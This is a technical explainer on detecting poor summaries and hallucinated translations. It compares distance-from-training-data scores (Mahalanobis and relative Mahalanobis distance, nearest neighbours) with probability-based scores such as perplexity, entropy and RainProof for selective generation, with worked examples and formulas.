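# Distance from training data as a predictor of bad summaries and translations

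## Background: generating text, judging it, and knowing when to abstain

A conditional language model, such as a summarizer or translator, generates an output text from an input text. Developers train it on pairs, such as articles with their summaries or sentences with their translations, but users may later give it texts quite different from those it was trained on. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) report one result of this mismatch in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They took PEGASUS, a summarization model, trained it further on BBC News articles with short summaries, and ran it on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For an article about a man who crashed his car and jumped into a creek to escape the police, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted." It produced the same summary for an article about a man who had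 found a skull-shaped crisp. Human readers gave both summaries the lowest possible rating, and Ren and colleagues describe the failure as common.

The sentence is good English, so its wording gives no warning to a user who has not read the article. A developer could instead measure how far the article or the summary lies from the model's training data, look at the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or have a separate model compare the two texts. How well each method works depends on whether it has to predict strange text or bad output.

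### From tokens to embeddings

Most of the models in this report are Transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. The original Transformer has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; the paper's English–German system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The encoder turns each input token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the basic version, and passes these vectors through six layers. Each layer mixes information from the other tokens into each vector, so the final vector for a word also reflects the sentence around it. These internal vectors are called hidden vectors.

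The decoder then builds the output one token at a time. At each step it combines the encoder's vectors with the tokens it has already produced, computes a hidden vector for the current position, and converts that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system selects a token, appends it, and repeats the step. If *x* is the input and *y* an output of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the steps:

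$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position *t*. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a bad token early on can make later ones worse.

Ren and colleagues reduce each text to a single vector by averaging. With $h_i$ for the encoder's final-layer vectors over the *L* input tokens, and $g_i$ for the decoder's final-layer vectors over the *T* output tokens, the input embedding *z* and the output embedding *w* are

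$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i \qquad\qquad w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} g_i$$

Averaging gives long and short articles vectors of the same size, so a system can compute distances between them, such as the Mahalanobis scores in the next section. It also blurs detail, so one wrong name in a thirty-word summary may barely move the average. The two embeddings also become available at different times. The encoder runs once and the decoder runs again for every new token, as *Universal Transformers* (2018) describes for a variant of the design. A system can therefore compute the input embedding and decline the job before generating a word, but it can compute the output embedding only after generating an output.

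The step probabilities yield a score of their own. Perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

If the model gave each token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. A perplexity of 1 would mean complete certainty at every step. Dividing by *T* keeps long outputs from scoring worse merely because they multiply more probabilities together. Some papers leave out the exponential or flip the sign. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) uses the average log-probability itself, so a high value means confidence. All these versions rank outputs in the same order or its exact reverse. They measure how probable the words were under the model, which can be high even when the statement is false.

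### Unfamiliar text and two kinds of uncertainty

Text is in-domain when it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not. For the BBC summarizer, unseen BBC articles are in-domain. Ren and colleagues count articles from other news publishers as near-OOD, and casual dialogues, forum threads and personal stories from Reddit as far-OOD. They checked this grading by measuring what percentage of all the distinct words in a test collection and the BBC training articles combined appear in both. The figure was 32.4% for unseen BBC articles and 31.1% for CNN and the Daily Mail, but 17.2% for the Reddit stories and 10.4% for one set of dialogues. The CNN articles that set off the copyright notice therefore differed very little from BBC ones in vocabulary. The gap between them is somewhat wider for longer runs of words, but still modest. Near-OOD text is difficult to deal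 with in practice because a model often handles it well enough that refusing all of it would discard good output.

A model can be unsure of the right output for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates it with a fair coin, where no amount of extra data will improve on a forecast of 50%. It often arises in language too, since an ambiguous phrase can be translated in two ways and a news article can have many decent summaries. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training data reduces it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English that has to work in a language with few available texts.

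Following earlier work on classifiers, Ren and colleagues treat perplexity as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and distance from the training data as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and they argue for using both on that basis. This split is only approximate. A model that has learned too little may also spread its probability over many tokens, which raises perplexity, so perplexity reflects both kinds of uncertainty. Distance does not capture ambiguity, since an ambiguous sentence of a familiar type is close to the training data however many readings it has. High perplexity also does not always mean a poor result, because a model with five good wordings available will give each a fairly low probability.

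### What counts as a good output

Testing whether a score predicts quality requires measuring quality, and those measurements are unreliable. Human ratings are the usual standard. Ren and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 100 summaries from each of four collections on a scale from 1 to 5, considering whether each summary was informative, fluent and faithful to the article. Three workers rated each summary, and the researchers divided the median rating by five, so the lowest possible rating is 0.2.

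Translation has more elaborate rating protocols. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark each error and its severity, and the score is calculated from these marks, generally by subtracting one point for a minor error and five for a major one. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters also mark errors, but they then choose an overall score between 0 and 100%. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) show raters several translations of the same text side by side and tie the scores to descriptions. A score of 85% or more means that a translation needs little or no proofreading, and 20% or less means that somebody has to translate the text from scratch. In their main trial, two professional translators who scored the same English–Japanese translation still differed by 17 to 20 points on average. When raters scored the same translation twice, their two scores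 differed by 8 to 14 points. No automatic score can agree perfectly with ratings this noisy. WMT (2026), the annual machine translation conference, nevertheless uses contrastive ESA scores to judge entries in its current quality prediction contest, and there is hardly a better standard available.

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often substitute automatic measures that compare the output with a reference, a summary or translation written by a person. The oldest of these measures count shared wording. ROUGE-1, common in summarization, counts shared single words. BLEU, its counterpart in translation, computes the fraction of the output's short word sequences that also occur in the reference and penalizes outputs that are too short. Legitimate differences in style can lower these scores. BBC reference summaries are typically one sentence long and CNN ones several, so a model that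 learned the BBC style loses ROUGE points on CNN articles even when its summary is fine. In the data of Ren and colleagues, average ROUGE-1 fell by more than half from BBC to CNN articles, while the average human rating fell by only about a tenth.

Learned metrics replace the counting with a neural network trained on human ratings. BLEURT takes the output and the reference as input, and COMET also takes the source text. Such metrics usually follow human judgment more closely. But in the 2025 WMT contest, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that simple reference-based measures, one of which only compares character sequences, outranked recent trained metrics at scoring individual segments. They call the result surprising and do not have a full explanation for it.

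None of these measures can warn a user about a bad translation, because they need a reference translation, and a user who had one would not need the machine's. Quality estimation predicts a translation's quality from only the source and the output. Lavie and colleagues illustrate the task with an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian" and the translation "I don't speak Spanish!", for which a suitable prediction is 25%. CometKiwi is a widely used quality estimation model. The name COMET can be confusing because some versions of COMET also need no reference. Guerreiro and colleagues call their reference-free version COMET-QE, while Ren and colleagues call theirs just "COMET".

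### Hallucinated translations

Hallucinations, translations that lose their connection to the source, are an extreme form of bad output. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, identify two prominent types, detached and oscillatory. A detached hallucination is fluent text whose content does not come from the source. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of a German sentence that invites guests to move into their rooms, open the windows and enjoy the view, which their model translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." They call this fully detached, and use "strongly detached" for outputs that keep a small part of the source, such as the name of a city. An oscillatory hallucination erroneously repeats words or phrases, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

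Guerreiro and colleagues do not count a mistranslated name or an omitted clause as a hallucination, however harmful, because the output is still a translation of the source. By that standard, the copyright notice closely resembles a fully detached hallucination, although it is a summary. Hallucinations are rare, which matters a great deal for detection. Earlier studies that Guerreiro and colleagues cite found rates between 0.2% and 2% on in-domain text.

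### Measuring a detector

A detector gives every text a score and flags those that score above a threshold. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes the usual way to evaluate a detector. Positives are the cases it is meant to catch, and negatives are the rest. The true positive rate is the share of positives that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under this curve is the AUROC.

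AUROC is also the chance that the detector scores a random positive above a random negative. A perfect detector reaches 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Garland and Berger included a system that assigned random scores, and its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.54 across six sets of translations. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score negatives above positives. Depending on the study, a positive may be an OOD text, a translation with an error, or a hallucination. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 for OOD texts may be useless for detecting the other two.

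Two detectors with the same AUROC can have ROC curves of different shapes, so researchers on hallucination often also report the false positive rate at 95% true positives. They set the threshold at which the detector catches 95% of hallucinations, then measure the share of other translations it flags, where lower is better. Suppose that share is 10%, and 200 of 100,000 translations are hallucinations. The detector then catches 190 of them and raises 9,980 false alarms, so only about one flag in 54 is correct. Neither AUROC nor the false positive rate reflects this, because neither depends on how rare hallucinations are.

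Quality comes in degrees, and for degrees researchers use Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Take every possible pair of outputs and check whether the score and the human rating put the pair in the same order. Without ties, tau is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. A tau of 0.3 corresponds to agreement on 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Values of that size are common when ranking single outputs. Ranking whole systems by their average ratings is much easier. When Zouhar and colleagues ranked translation systems using only part of their ratings, the tau between that ranking and the full one was about 0.8.

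### Selective generation

In selective generation, a system shows an output only if its predicted quality is high enough, and otherwise abstains. It may abstain by hiding the generated text or by switching off the summary feature for that article. To compare predictors, Ren and colleagues withhold a growing share of the outputs, lowest predicted quality first, and plot the average quality of the rest against the share withheld, called the abstention rate. A good predictor removes the bad outputs early, so its curve rises quickly.

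We can draw a small curve from five of the summaries that Ren and colleagues print, all produced by the BBC-trained model from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Their warning score, shown below, combines perplexity with a distance from the training data, and a higher value predicts a worse summary.

| Abstention rate | Summary withheld at this step | Warning score | Its human rating | Average rating of the rest |
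|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | – | – | 0.48 |
| 20% | creek escape ("All images are copyrighted.") | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 40% | skull-shaped crisp (same text) | 0.66 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 60% | a vague line about the TV series *Poldark* | 0.62 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 80% | a stranger's kind note to a student | 0.11 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The last summary left, about the football club Rangers, has a warning score of 0.10 and a rating of 0.8. Suppose a poorer score withheld the summary about the student first and the rest in the same order as before. The average rating would drop to 0.40 at the first step and reach 0.80 only when one summary remained.

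Real curves climb far less steeply than the one in the table, because Ren and colleagues chose these examples from the two extremes of their warning score, and most outputs fall in between. How often a system should abstain depends on how harmful a bad summary is compared with having none, which a curve doesn't show. In the table, raising the abstention rate from 60% to 80% withholds a good summary and improves nothing, whereas stopping at 20% still shows a reader one copyright notice.

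## The case for distance from training data

The warning score in that table includes distance from the training data because low perplexity on unfamiliar text is weak evidence that a summary is good. Training adjusts a summarizer until it assigns high probability to the reference summaries of its training articles, but it doesn't test the model on an article unlike all of them. Given such an article, the model may produce an adequate summary or unrelated text, such as a copyright notice. The same network produces the model's probabilities, so they are equally untested on such articles.

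Two examples in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) show distance from training data detecting failures that the model's own probabilities missed. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained mBART, a multilingual model, to translate English into German, then gave it French. It returned one French sentence unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, the uncertainty computed from the model's probabilities was 0.05, close to complete confidence, while the uncertainty computed from distance was 0.97. They also asked T5, a question-answering model that had learned mostly from English, a question in Russian about the capital of Romania. It answered with fragments of Russian words. One probability-based score was 0.03, and the distance score was 0.94. They suggest that when an input is so unlike the training data, the model falls back on tokens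 that are frequent in general.

These are selected examples, and the same lists include a counterexample. The English–German model poorly translated "So what?" as "Was also?". The sentence came from the in-domain test set and had a moderate distance score of 0.39, while its probability-based score was 0.99. Distance can only help detect errors caused by unfamiliar text.

The case for distance rests on how densely the training texts are packed around a new input. Each training text is a point located by its embedding. Where the points are dense, the model had many similar texts to learn from, and where they are sparse it had few. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore treat low density as high uncertainty. The embeddings come from the model itself, so two texts that share few words may still get similar vectors if the model processes them in similar ways. What it learned from one should then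 carry over to the other. Earlier work on text classification also found that such embeddings separate familiar from unfamiliar text. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy and colleagues (2021) found that fine-tuned Transformers give in-domain utterances homogeneous representations, which sets other utterances apart.

Distance also takes little compute to calculate. Much of the earlier work on epistemic uncertainty relied on ensembles, in which developers train several copies of a model and measure how much they disagree. In a timing test by Vazhentsev and colleagues, one translation model took 150 seconds to translate the test texts, and computing the Mahalanobis distance (MD) of the inputs added 2 seconds. The ensembles took about 9,500 seconds. The accompanying text gives the overhead of distance methods as 18–20%, but the listed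 times work out to about 1% for MD and 13% for the slowest variant. Perplexity also adds almost no compute, so distance is faster only than ensembles.

A developer can compute MD without examples of OOD text. Vazhentsev and colleagues count this as an advantage over detectors trained on labelled OOD examples, which may fail on kinds of text that those examples did not cover. The developer does need a sample of the training data and access to the model's hidden vectors. *RainProof* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) presents a detector that uses output probabilities instead, because many companies release their models only through an interface that does not expose hidden vectors.

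### Computing the Mahalanobis distance

Both teams begin by describing the cloud of training embeddings with a single Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. It has a mean $\mu$, which is the centre of the cloud, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the embeddings spread in each direction and which coordinates rise and fall together. From *N* training embeddings $z_i$, these are

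$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i \qquad\qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top$$

The Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding *z* is then

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

In one dimension, this is the squared difference from the mean divided by the variance, so a value two standard deviations from the mean has an MD of 4. In *d* dimensions, the formula does the same along each of the cloud's own axes (the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$) and adds up the results:

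$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Here $l_j$ is how far *z* lies from the mean along axis *j*, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training data along that axis. A deviation of a given size adds more to the distance along axes where the training texts vary less.

The average MD of the training data equals the number of dimensions, which is 512 for the translator that Ren and colleagues trained. An MD of 500 is therefore close to average for that model. An MD can be interpreted only by comparing it with the MD of in-domain text.

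Ren and colleagues fit two Gaussians once, one to input embeddings and one to output embeddings. The input embeddings come from a sample of the training data (10,000 BBC articles for the summarizer and 100,000 sentences for the translator). The output embeddings come from the human-written references, which they pass through the decoder as if the model had produced them. The input MD of a new article is the distance of its embedding from the input Gaussian, and the output MD of its summary is the distance of the summary's embedding from the output Gaussian.

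### Subtracting a background

Plain MD has a weakness in high dimensions. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) introduced relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) to fix it in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. This earlier Google team, with the same first author, studied classifiers of images, DNA sequences and short user requests, where the usual practice is to fit one Gaussian per class.

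In a simulation of this problem, the researchers generated in-domain data with 1,024 coordinates and two classes that differ only in the first coordinate, where they have means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The OOD points have means of −3 and 3 in that coordinate, eight standard deviations from the nearest class, and resemble the in-domain points in all the others. The first coordinate alone would separate OOD from in-domain points perfectly, yet MD to the nearest class had an AUROC of only 0.83. The first coordinate adds about 64 to the MD of an OOD point, but the other 1,023 coordinates add about 1,023 to the MD of every point, with a standard deviation of about 45. This random variation often hides the difference.

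Real embeddings behaved similarly. Ren, Fort and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and used a related collection, CIFAR-10, as near-OOD data. The two collections differed clearly along the 120 axes with the largest variance but hardly at all along the rest, which still contributed a large part of the total distance. MD had an AUROC of 0.75.

Their remedy was to fit a second Gaussian to a background collection and subtract the distance to it:

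$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

For a classifier, the background was the whole training set without its class labels. Along axes unrelated to the classes, the class Gaussians and the background Gaussian are nearly identical, so their contributions cancel. In the simulation, RMD separated the two groups perfectly, and on the photographs its AUROC was 0.81.

RMD's advantage over MD depends on the embeddings. With BERT, a pre-trained language model, RMD raised the AUROC for spotting out-of-scope user requests from MD's 0.75 to 0.92. After the researchers fine-tuned BERT on in-domain requests, MD alone reached 0.98 and RMD did no better. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative axes. MD's weakness persists in vision, however. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports an average AUROC of only 0.69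 for plain MD on near-OOD images and describes RMD as the variant tailored to such cases.

A summarizer has no classes, so Ren and colleagues used the Gaussian fitted to all the training data, which had been the background for classifiers, as the foreground. They fitted a new background Gaussian to a much broader collection of text. For the summarizer, they used 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of English web pages. For the translator, they used 100,000 English–French sentence pairs from ParaCrawl, another web collection, because this model works on single sentences. An article has a high input RMD if it is much farther from the BBC articles than from web pages in general.

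For the output background, Ren and colleagues run the BBC-trained summarizer on C4's web pages and embed what it generates, because C4 has no reference summaries. They also use model outputs for translation, even though ParaCrawl includes translations, because a model often does worse on unfamiliar text. A background of its own outputs therefore contains its typical faults and contrasts more sharply with the human-written references in the foreground. For example, if the summarizer outputs the copyright notice for many web pages, the notice lies close to the background and far from the references, so its output RMD is high.

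The output score therefore measures both how unfamiliar the subject matter is and how closely an output resembles what the model produces when it can't handle its input well. The second should help catch bad summaries. The drawback is that the foreground is human writing and the background is machine writing, so even a good in-domain summary may score slightly higher because a machine wrote it.

### A worked example

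A two-dimensional example shows how MD and RMD can disagree. Suppose the training embeddings have mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in both coordinates. The background has mean (1, 0), variance 4 in the first coordinate and variance 1 in the second. The coordinates are uncorrelated, so each distance is a sum of two fractions.

| | Point A at (2, 0) | Point B at (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| MD to the training data | 2²/1 + 0²/1 = 4 | 0²/1 + 3²/1 = 9 |
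| MD to the background | (2−1)²/4 + 0²/1 = 0.25 | (0−1)²/4 + 3²/1 = 9.25 |
| RMD | 3.75 | −0.25 |

MD ranks B as more unusual than A, because B is three standard deviations from the training mean and A is only two. RMD ranks A as more unusual, because A is only half a background standard deviation from the background mean. B is equally unusual for both collections, since the second coordinate has the same mean and variance in each, so its squared distance of 9 cancels when RMD subtracts the background distance from the training distance.

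The first coordinate might stand for subject matter, and the second for some property that varies as much among BBC articles as on the web, such as sentence length. RMD would then correctly flag A, an article on a subject the BBC rarely covers, and not B, which has long sentences.

But RMD ignores the second coordinate, so it gives B the same score, −0.25, as the centre of the training data, (0, 0). This is a mistake if B is unlike anything in the training data or on the web, as a string of shuffled words might be. RMD suits text from another domain, but plain MD may be better at flagging text that resembles nothing at all.

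Ren and colleagues take a negative RMD to suggest that a text is relatively in-domain and a positive one that it is OOD. This is a rough guide, because zero is not an exact boundary. MD is one part of the log-density of a Gaussian:

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{MD}(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The determinant $|\Sigma|$ grows with the volume that the cloud fills. With $p$ for the density of the training Gaussian and $p_0$ for that of the background, the log of their ratio is

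$$\log\frac{p_0(z)}{p(z)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{RMD}(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}$$

RMD drops the last term. In the example, the determinants are 4 for the background and 1 for the training data, so the two densities are equal where RMD is log 4, or about 1.39. The point (1, 0) has an RMD of 1, which would count as OOD because it is positive, although the training density there is about a fifth higher than the background density.

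The missing term is the same for every text, so it doesn't change their ranking or affect AUROC or Kendall's tau. It does matter when a developer chooses a threshold, because it can become large over hundreds of dimensions. Setting the threshold on held-out in-domain text is safer. Darrin and colleagues, for example, set theirs so that at least 80% of in-domain text passes.

### The link to a logistic classifier

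A developer could also train a classifier to distinguish embeddings of the training data from embeddings of the background data. Ren and colleagues do this with logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, $\beta^\top z + \beta_0$, and converts it into a probability. The weighted sum, called the logit, is the log of the odds that the embedding comes from the background. They use the logit as the warning score and name the method "binary logits". The probability would rank texts in the same order, but its values crowd together near 0 and 1. The input version of the method uses input embeddings, and the output version uses embeddings of decoded outputs.

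Under certain conditions, RMD and binary logits are the same score. Assume that both clouds are Gaussian and that the two samples are equally large. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that *z* comes from the background are then the log of the density ratio above, which is half the RMD plus a constant. Written out, each MD contains a quadratic term, $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ for the training data and $z^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}z$ for the background. If the two covariance matrices are equal, these terms cancel and leave

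$$\text{logit} = (\mu_0-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \text{constant}$$

This is linear in *z*, which is the form that logistic regression fits.

RMD estimates the two covariances separately and keeps the quadratic terms. Without those terms, the score is linear and rises in only one direction, so it can miss unfamiliar text that lies in another. In the example, if all variances were 1, the logit would be the first coordinate minus one half. A point at (−5, 0) would then score −5.5 and seem thoroughly in-domain, although it lies five standard deviations from the training mean, on the side away from the background. With the original variances, its MD is 25 and its background MD is 9, so its RMD is 16 and it counts as very strange.

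Logistic regression does not need either cloud to be Gaussian, and it uses whatever best separates the two. In tests by Ren and colleagues, it often separated in-domain from OOD text more sharply than RMD did, but it was worse at telling near-OOD from far-OOD text.

### Does one Gaussian fit?

MD and RMD both assume that one Gaussian describes the training embeddings. If the embeddings form several clusters, the mean may fall in a gap between them. Suppose half the training articles cluster around −1 on some axis and half around 1. An article at 0 then has an MD of zero, even though no training article is near it. Classifiers avoid this by using a separate Gaussian for each class. Darrin and colleagues note that a text generator has no obvious classes to use, unless every token in the vocabulary counts as one.

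Darrin and colleagues also checked the single-Gaussian assumption in an appendix to their paper. They took encoder embeddings of in-domain and OOD sentences from translation models and reduced them with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. The plotted embeddings have several centres, and Darrin and colleagues call the assumption flawed for text generation. The plots are evidence against the assumption, because a PCA projection of a Gaussian is also Gaussian and has one centre. However, they are not a statistical test, and they cover only two combinations of language and model. They also don't measure how far the embeddings depart from a Gaussian or how much worse MD performs as a result.

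The Gaussian assumption behind MD is, strictly speaking, false for image classifiers, but how much this harms detection seems to vary from model to model. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied the Henze–Zirkler test of normality to the embeddings of each class and rejected normality at the 5% level. With thousands of images per class, the test detects even slight departures from normality, so the result does not prove that MD ranks images badly. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that MD is among the best detectors for some image models and much worse for others. They traced this to large differences in the lengths of the embedding vectors, which a Gaussian fits poorly. Rescaling every vector to the same length improved MD consistently across 44 models.

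Sun and colleagues propose a score that does not use a Gaussian. They rescale all embeddings to length one, measure the straight-line distance from the new embedding to every training embedding, and take the *k*-th smallest distance as the warning score. An article in the gap between two clusters now scores high, because all its neighbours are far away. They compared the score with MD on an image classifier, setting each threshold to let 95% of in-domain images through. MD also let 38% of OOD images through, compared with 29% for the nearest-neighbour score.

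The method has its own drawbacks. Someone has to choose *k*, and Sun and colleagues chose 50 for one collection of images and 200 for another. The system must also store every training embedding it uses, although search software can handle billions of them in milliseconds. Ren and colleagues tried the score on summarization with *k* set to 1,000 and found it weaker than RMD in most cases, though they noted that another *k* might have done better.

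Robust density estimation (RDE) keeps the Gaussian but fits it more carefully. Yoo, Jang and colleagues developed it in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) to catch texts in which an attacker has swapped words to fool a classifier. In the 768-dimensional embeddings of BERT and a related model, they found that the variance along some axes was as small as $10^{-12}$. Since MD divides by the variance, tiny errors along such an axis can dominate the score. They also found outliers, which pulled the estimated mean towards them and distorted the covariance.

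RDE first uses a non-linear form of PCA to reduce the embeddings to their most informative directions. It then looks for the most compact subset of training texts, the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and fits the Gaussian to those texts alone. Yoo and colleagues tested RDE on 30 combinations of data, attack and model, and it had the best AUROC in 29. When Vazhentsev and colleagues applied it to translation, summarization and question answering, plain MD usually did better, so a fix for one kind of embedding may not help with another.

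### Averaging and the unfamiliar sentence

Using these embeddings also assumes that the detail lost in averaging is unimportant. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that averaging the final layer was the most stable of the options they compared, which included taking the largest value in each coordinate.

Averaging also hides which part of a text is unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues recover some of this information by leaving out one sentence at a time. They compute the score of the whole article, delete a sentence, and compute the score again:

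$$\text{score of sentence } i = \text{score of the article} - \text{score of the article without sentence } i$$

A sentence gets a positive score if removing it makes the article look more like the training data. In one example, a news article had tweets with emojis mixed into it, probably because of how it was collected from the web. The tweets received positive scores and the main text negative ones. An editor could use these scores to clean an article before summarizing it. With the input score, the method needs one more run of the encoder per sentence, so a long article takes noticeably more computation. One example also doesn't show how often the scores would agree with a human reader.

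### The background and the model's earlier training

RMD also relies on a broad background. If the background consisted only of Reddit posts, RMD would compare every text with BBC articles and Reddit posts, and a medical leaflet, far from both, could receive almost any score. Ren and colleagues tested how much the choice of background matters by replacing ParaCrawl with single sentences from C4. The AUROC of input RMD changed by no more than 0.05 on eight of nine test collections, and by 0.12 on the ninth, which contains legal texts. They conclude that the method is robust to this choice. But both backgrounds are large samples of the web, so the test does not show how RMD would perform with a narrow one.

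A model's embeddings may also fail to separate unfamiliar text from familiar text. Training rewards a model for predicting the right output, which it may learn to do while mapping unfamiliar inputs close to familiar ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues saw signs of this in a classifier of bacterial DNA. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, its accuracy on test data rose from 82% to 86%, while the AUROC of MD for spotting unknown bacteria fell from 0.66 to 0.53, little better than guessing. RMD improved over the same period and then levelled off, ending at 0.69. A developer who relies on MD should therefore check it again after further training, even if the model's accuracy has improved.

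The argument's first premise, that a model has learned little about regions its training data does not cover, is also weaker for a pre-trained model. PEGASUS had learned from a great deal of other text before Ren and colleagues trained it on BBC articles, and distance from the BBC articles does not reflect that earlier training. An article can be far from the BBC collection and still be of a kind that the model learned to handle earlier.

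## The case for the model's own probabilities

The model's own probabilities do reflect its earlier training, because all of its weights help to produce them. They also apply to a particular output and can differ from one word to the next, whereas input distance is the same for good and bad translations of a sentence, because they share the same input embedding. Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, used Whisper, a speech model, to translate a Vietnamese recording that mentions elephants and giraffes. Whisper gave "elephants" a high probability, but when translating the word for giraffes, it gave every candidate a low probability and output "raccoons".

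Training also works on these probabilities directly. At each step of a training example, the model incurs a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token in the reference. Suppose that in some context a share $q_v$ of the references continue with token *v*. The average loss is then

$$-\sum_{v} q_v \log p_v$$

which is smallest when $p_v = q_v$ for every token. With enough data and capacity, a model would give a word a probability of 0.7 if human translators choose it 70% of the time. Nobody trains a translator to have informative Mahalanobis distances.

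The probability scores are also more practical than MD and RMD because they need neither training data nor hidden vectors. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) points out that even commercial services often return the probabilities of the selected tokens and of a few likely alternatives.

### Scores from a single run

The simplest scores are perplexity and the average log-probability behind it. Some researchers use the probability of the whole output instead, which penalizes length.

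Token entropy takes in the whole distribution at a step:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log_2 p_v$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest, at the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. Averaging the entropy over the generation steps gives a score for the output. Like perplexity, this score can be computed without running the model again.

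Entropy does not depend on which token the model selected. If "elephants" has a probability of 0.9 and "raccoons" 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits whichever word the model selects. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) give this as the reason the probability of the selected tokens was better than entropy at finding poor translations in their tests.

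RainProof, the detector of Darrin and colleagues, uses the same distributions. At each step it measures how far the next-token distribution *p* is from the uniform distribution *u*, which gives every token the same probability. The measure is the Rényi divergence,

$$D_\alpha(p \,\|\, u) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log_2 \sum_{v} \frac{p_v^{\alpha}}{u_v^{\alpha-1}}$$

and the score is its average over the output. A smaller α gives unlikely tokens more influence. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a uniform *u* equals the maximum entropy minus the entropy of *p*. In that case RainProof's score is simply entropy turned upside down.

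Consider the German sentence "Ich werde anfangen", which *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) uses to explain how ambiguity affects training. Suppose the model has written "I will" and its vocabulary has only four words. The table shows three distributions it might compute for the next word, with α close to 1.

| Probabilities of "begin", "start", "stop", "cat" | Log-probability of "begin" | Entropy | Divergence from uniform |
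|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | −1.03 | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

An output of three tokens with these three distributions would have a RainProof score of 0.87, the average of the last column.

Darrin and colleagues flag outputs that score above a threshold, which by this formula are the ones with the most peaked distributions. But they also describe the score as the model's average uncertainty, which should be highest for flat distributions. A developer should therefore check on known examples whether high or low scores mark unfamiliar text. Very peaked distributions can be a bad sign, because translation models sometimes copy a foreign sentence to the output with high confidence.

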